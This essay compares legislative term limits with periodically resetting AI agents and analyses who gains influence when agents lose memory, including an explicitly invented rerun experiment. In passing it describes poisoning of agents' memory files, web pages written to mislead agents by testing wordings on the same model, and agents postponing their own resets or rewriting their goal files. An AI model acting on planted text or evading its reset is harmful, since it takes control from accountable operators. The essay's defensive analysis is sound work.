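Operators who want to prevent agents from building up their own goals or resources have good reason to reset them, but other people have good reason to want a record of what each session did. A log that the agents can't read would preserve the safety benefit of the reset. It would help expose an abusive operator only if someone outside the operator's control could read it and the operator couldn't alter it.

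## How far the legislative evidence applies to AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of legislative term limits with agent resets, so the argument for comparing them rests on analogy. Two works come fairly close, though they are concerned with collusion and shared norms more than with who gains power when agents start afresh. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, look for AI equivalents of the ways human institutions prevent collusion, including staff rotation. Regulators rotate officials because someone who deals with the same industry for years may start to see things as the industry does. *Governance by Design* (2026) applies a sociological theory of institutions to large populations of agents, and proposes institutions that detect an abrupt reset and put the agent through onboarding again.

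The argument that resets shift power has four steps:

1. A reset removes what an agent has learned on the job.
2. The work still needs that knowledge.
3. Whoever or whatever supplies the knowledge shapes the decision.
4. Control therefore passes to the supplier.

Critics of term limits made the same argument about legislators in 1990.

### What a reset removes, and whether the work needs it

Legislators who reach their limit take most of their knowledge with them, but colleagues can still phone them, and many move to the senate. Their replacements are rarely new to politics. Niemi and Rulison report that these replacements are at least as likely to have held elected office before as new members in states without limits.

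A reset removes more of what an agent learned than a term limit removes of what a legislator learned, because no one can consult an ended session the way they could call a former legislator. The model's trained skill remains intact. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares an agent without memory to a skilled person with amnesia, who could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. This comparison fits better than one with a first-term legislator, who has a lot to learn but does learn it.

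The same essay argues that nearly every job rewards learning, and that even someone who enters data gets to know the common errors. The MIT island experiment supports this only in part. Thirty hours of notes helped agents with several tasks, but agents with and without notes did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn that skill within the hour. An operator whose work is like this loses little knowledge at each reset, so whoever could supply that knowledge gains little influence.

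It is also hard to show how much legislatures need the lost knowledge. Niemi and Rulison concluded that term limits made lawmaking more chaotic but found no clear evidence that the resulting laws were better or worse. Either someone else supplied what members no longer knew, or that knowledge mattered less to the final law than critics expected. California offers some support for the first explanation. Its bills became broader and more complex after term limits, perhaps because members relied more on staff to draft them.

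### Supplying knowledge and controlling decisions

Editing an agent's notes changes what it does. One of the MIT agents had learned to throw a block in mid-jump. After the researchers deleted every mention of this technique, the agent took 19 minutes to get a block onto the island's highest point instead of 60 seconds. But it did better at a related task, moving as many objects as possible up there, apparently because it went back to a slower and more reliable method. An operator who removes one piece of knowledge may therefore unintentionally change other decisions the agent makes.

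A change in an agent's behavior may not change the final result. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement and gave its inhabitants false information. Inhabitants who trusted the source made about 900 useless attempts in each simulated week, while those who distrusted it made none. A separate program checked every attempt against the actual state of the settlement and refused all 5,455.

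Legislatures have weaker checks of the same kind. A lobbyist may mislead a new committee chair, but the bill usually still needs approval from the other chamber and the governor. Nonpartisan staff also gave new members much information but gained little power, largely because others chose the questions the staff answered.

The last step of the argument is therefore too strong. A supplier gains control if it can choose what to pass on, has a reason to prefer one result, and faces no effective check. Memory stores, orchestrators and outside parties meet these conditions to different degrees.

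### Legislative staff and memory stores

A memory store resembles legislative staff because both hold institutional memory. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs and builds circuit boards. Its model, Claude Opus 5.5, remembers nothing between sessions. Before the agent uses a machine, it reads that machine's records, which include its settings, limits and a log of every past action. The developers can switch to another model and keep the records, so in this workshop the records are harder to replace than the model.

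The comparison with staff fails because a file has no aims, such as helping a party or winning a promotion. A file also can't volunteer information as an analyst might, so a session gets only what its software loads or finds. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can take precedence over newer evidence because a search ranks it higher.

The people and agents who write the file may well have aims. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits that three agents on the chat platform Discord made to text files over 22 days, 71 of them to the agents' main memory files. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a false entry during one ordinary interaction and affect the agent long after that session ends. Legislators usually know which aides work for a party, but an agent may be unable to tell a planted entry from a neutral one unless the store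 records who wrote it.

### Leaders, governors and orchestrators

Orchestrators resemble legislative leaders because they assign work, and governors because they keep operating while the membership changes. In the design that *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the orchestrator's long-term memory holds users' preferences, plans that worked and records of each agent's speed and reliability. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the orchestration layer can also enforce rules, such as requiring a supervisory agent to approve a plan before other agents carry it out. The orchestrator generally decides which part of its own context a new agent receives, as the blog post *Agent orchestrators are bad* points out. To have similar power, a governor would need to assign legislators to committees and write all their briefing papers.

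Legislative leaders also depend on their members more than orchestrators depend on worker agents. Members choose the Speaker and can rebel, as Arizona's moderate Republicans did, while workers have no vote. An orchestrator also doesn't need to promise future posts to get work done, as a Speaker does. The evidence that leaders lost influence under term limits therefore gives little reason to expect that resets would weaken orchestrators.

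Resets may also make it harder for agents to act together. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiated over how much time each would get, with memory that lasted for one round, one task or several tasks. They began to appeal to coalitions and reputations only when they could expect a long-term benefit. Parties preserve legislators' alliances after individual members leave, but agents that start afresh have no such organization unless someone gives them a shared record. An operator worried about collusion therefore has a good reason to reset them.

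The comparison with governors is also limited because governors have their own policy agendas, while an orchestrator that only follows fixed rules has none.

### Lobbyists and the people who write what agents read

Agents read web pages, emails and product manuals, often written by people who want a particular decision. These writers are the closest equivalent to lobbyists. According to OpenStax, legislators became more likely to consult lobbyists about bills after term limits. Similarly, an agent that has lost its notes on a supplier may have to return to the supplier's website.

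Under term limits, lobbyists lose old friendships and have to persuade each group of new members, who differ from one another. Someone who writes a web page to mislead AI agents doesn't depend on such friendships. New sessions of one model also all run on the same weights, so a text that misleads one session has a good chance of misleading the next. The writer may even be able to rent the same model and try different wordings until one works.

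Suppose a misleading document has a 30% chance of fooling each of 51 legislators, and they judge it independently. The chance that it fools a majority is only about 0.1%. For 51 agents that share a weakness in their weights, that chance could be close to 30%, because they may all fail together. Neither calculation is realistic, since legislators influence each other and agents with different notes may react differently. The 13 MIT agents had the same weights and starting files, and they took up many of the same activities but developed distinct histories.

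### A disposition that survives, and a mandate that agents lack

Because the agents share weights, a common disposition also survives every reset. Legislatures can show similar continuity when their members change. Niemi and Rulison cite interest-group ratings suggesting that new members were ideologically similar to the people they replaced, probably because the same districts elected them.

The less an agent retains from its own work, the more its decisions depend on its training and on the text it receives. The company that trains the model therefore keeps some influence over every session, a role with no close equivalent in a state capitol. Changing the model might remove an unwanted disposition, but a new model name doesn't guarantee that the disposition is gone. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could escape a sanction on one model by releasing a version with 1% of its parameters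 changed.

The most important difference is that legislators have a mandate from voters and agents have none. When a lobbyist gains power from a legislator, the voters who elected that legislator lose some of theirs, but returning control from an agent to its operator may be the purpose of a reset. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* favors bounded tasks because they keep models focused and predictable. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* mentions that agents might have to forget sensitive data when a task ends. Staff rotation is a closer precedent for resetting agents than term limits, because an agency rotates its own employees to protect its own judgment.

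But this defense of resets works only if they give control to an accountable operator. Voters adopted term limits partly to regain control of their legislatures, but some of the influence went to governors and partisan staff. An operator who resets agents to regain control could lose some of it to whoever writes the memory file.

### An invented test of who makes a difference

One way to find out is to replace one component at a time and repeat the same decisions. The following example is invented.

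A company uses 50 worker agents to choose suppliers for its orders. It resets the workers every hour, but one orchestrator runs for 30 days and all the workers use a shared memory file. Two operators write the instructions and can change anything in the system. Over those 30 days, the company runs 50 × 24 × 30 = 36,000 worker sessions. Term limits removed just over 2,200 state legislators between 1996 and 2010, according to Niemi and Rulison, and the company ends that many sessions in less than two days.

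The company has saved the complete state of the system before each of 100 orders. It restores each state and reruns the decision, first with nothing changed and then with one component replaced.

| What the company changes | Decisions that differ from the original | Difference net of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | – |
| New worker sessions | 8 | 3 |
| Blank memory file | 30 | 25 |
| Different orchestrator | 45 | 40 |

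The unchanged rerun is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can make a different decision the second time. Subtracting five from each of the other results roughly corrects for this. That leaves three decisions for the new workers, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error on that figure would be about seven either way if the reruns were independent samples. The effects of the file and the orchestrator are much too large to dismiss as chance.

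The decision on an order therefore depends heavily on what is in the file and which orchestrator is running, and only a little on which worker session handles it. The workers' weights stayed the same throughout, so the small effect of new sessions doesn't mean the model is unimportant. A different model might have changed most of the decisions.

The table also doesn't show who has control. The 25 decisions that depend on the file might reflect a rule the operators wrote, a mistake by an earlier worker or a claim copied from a supplier's website. To find out, the company could delete each author's entries in turn and repeat the test. It could also restart the old orchestrator with the same instructions but no context. If 35 of the 40 decisions still changed, most of the orchestrator's effect would come from the context it had built up during the month.

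The direction of the changes also matters. If the 40 orders were spread among a dozen suppliers, the orchestrator affected who got them, but no one obviously gained. If 35 of them had originally gone to one firm, the operators should ask why the old orchestrator preferred it.

Neither operator appears in the table, although they may have the most control. The company could test this by rerunning the orders under each operator's instructions alone. If one operator's instructions reproduced 95 of the original decisions and the other's only 60, the first operator would have had more control, even if both had the same permissions.

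### Why the shares need not add up

The net effects add up to 68 (3 + 25 + 40), but the other 32 decisions can't be attributed to the operators or to anyone else, because some decisions may depend on two components at once. If the file contains a warning about a supplier and the orchestrator passes it to the worker, replacing either the file or the orchestrator can change the order, so the decision counts twice. If all 100 decisions worked like this, each replacement would change 100 and the total would be 200.

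The opposite can happen when components duplicate each other. If both the file and the orchestrator's context contain the warning, removing one copy changes nothing. Replacing the file and the context one at a time would therefore make the warning seem to have no effect, although removing both copies would change the order.

The company can check for overlap by replacing the file and the orchestrator together. Suppose this changes 50 decisions beyond those expected to change by chance. The separate effects add up to 65, so about 15 decisions would have changed whichever one the company replaced, assuming that no decision changes only when both are replaced.

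Marsden and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in their simulated settlement, where a tribunal judged who had sabotaged the mine. Hiding the inhabitants' beliefs from the tribunal reduced false accusations from 4 to 0 in 102 verdicts when the tribunal had full physical evidence, and from 60 to 0 when it had none. The reduction was 15 times as large without physical evidence.

Their work is also the closest real precedent for the invented test. In one part, they kept the settlement's rules and records fixed and replaced all five minds that carried out its duties with a language model. The number of accepted actions in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429, so how much work got done depended heavily on the minds. The settlement still never accepted the same work twice, probably because of the rules. None of the model's 2,581 claims to have finished a duty was false, so the experiment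 didn't test whether the rules would have caught a false one.

The researchers also killed the minds in the middle of a task and restarted them. The original minds recovered their duties from the settlement's records in all three of their runs and were working again within 20 simulated minutes. The records made this possible because the researchers had designed them to, and no capable agent was trying to get around the rules. An orchestrator in a real company may keep far less complete records.

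### Comparing reruns with term-limited states

Researchers who study term limits can't make this kind of comparison, because they can't restore Michigan's House of 1998 with its departed members and hold the same votes again. Niemi and Rulison call the states "a natural experiment of sorts", because some adopted limits and others didn't. States without limits serve roughly as the unchanged rerun, but they differ from term-limited states in many other ways, while the company's reruns differ in only one component.

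One advantage of comparing states is that the comparison covers years in which people adapted, while a rerun with a blank memory file captures only the immediate loss. Workers might rebuild the useful notes within a week, and the file's lasting effect would then be much smaller than 25 decisions. They might also fill the file with new mistakes.

A rerun also can't show how other people would have reacted. A supplier that lost an order might have cut its price the next day, and that would have affected later orders. A fuller test would run two copies of the whole system side by side for a month, one with the old file and one without it. That would be more like comparing Ohio with Indiana, except that the two systems would start out identical.

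### What the legislative repairs suggest

Lengthening a term limit gives legislators more time to learn. Lengthening an agent's sessions does the same, but it can bring back the idleness and errors that made the operator reset the agent. "Agent orchestrators are bad" describes a similar choice for agents that hand work to others, comparing the harm from a long context with the harm from losing information in the handover. If the lost information does more harm, the handover isn't worth making. The post's guess is that this is true of most tasks, but an operator can measure it. If long sessions spoil 10 of every 100 tasks and resets spoil 15, the resets need some other justification, such as safety.

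Better training is likely to help agents more than it helps legislators. Niemi and Rulison doubt that training can fully replace a legislator's lost time in office, but an agent can load an earlier session's notes in seconds. Since notes can pass on mistakes as easily as skills, it matters who writes them and who checks them. JARVIS sensibly bars the agent from moving a machine until the machine's emergency stop, limits and safe position are recorded from a source other than assumption.

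For AI agents, the equivalent of permanent nonpartisan staff might be a memory store that records where each entry came from. Marsden and colleagues have evidence that this can work. They required each warning about the mine to keep the reading it had replaced, so that the tribunal could tell a sudden alarm from an old one. False accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. Better records produced this improvement without any change to the minds, although its size is specific to their settlement.

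North Dakota's ban on legislators proposing changes to their own limits may be the most useful precedent. An agent or orchestrator that can postpone its own reset, or rewrite the file that sets its goals, can weaken the operator's control without anyone deciding to allow it. Operators can put those settings where the agents can't change them. This restriction has less of a drawback for agents than for legislators, because an agent has no voters who might want it to stay.

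Bans on lobbying by former members have no useful equivalent for AI agents. A session that has ended can't take a job with a supplier. An outside party can still exploit access to the same model, and a two-year wait wouldn't prevent that. Operators could have a different model check important decisions, which would help as long as the two models don't share the same weakness.
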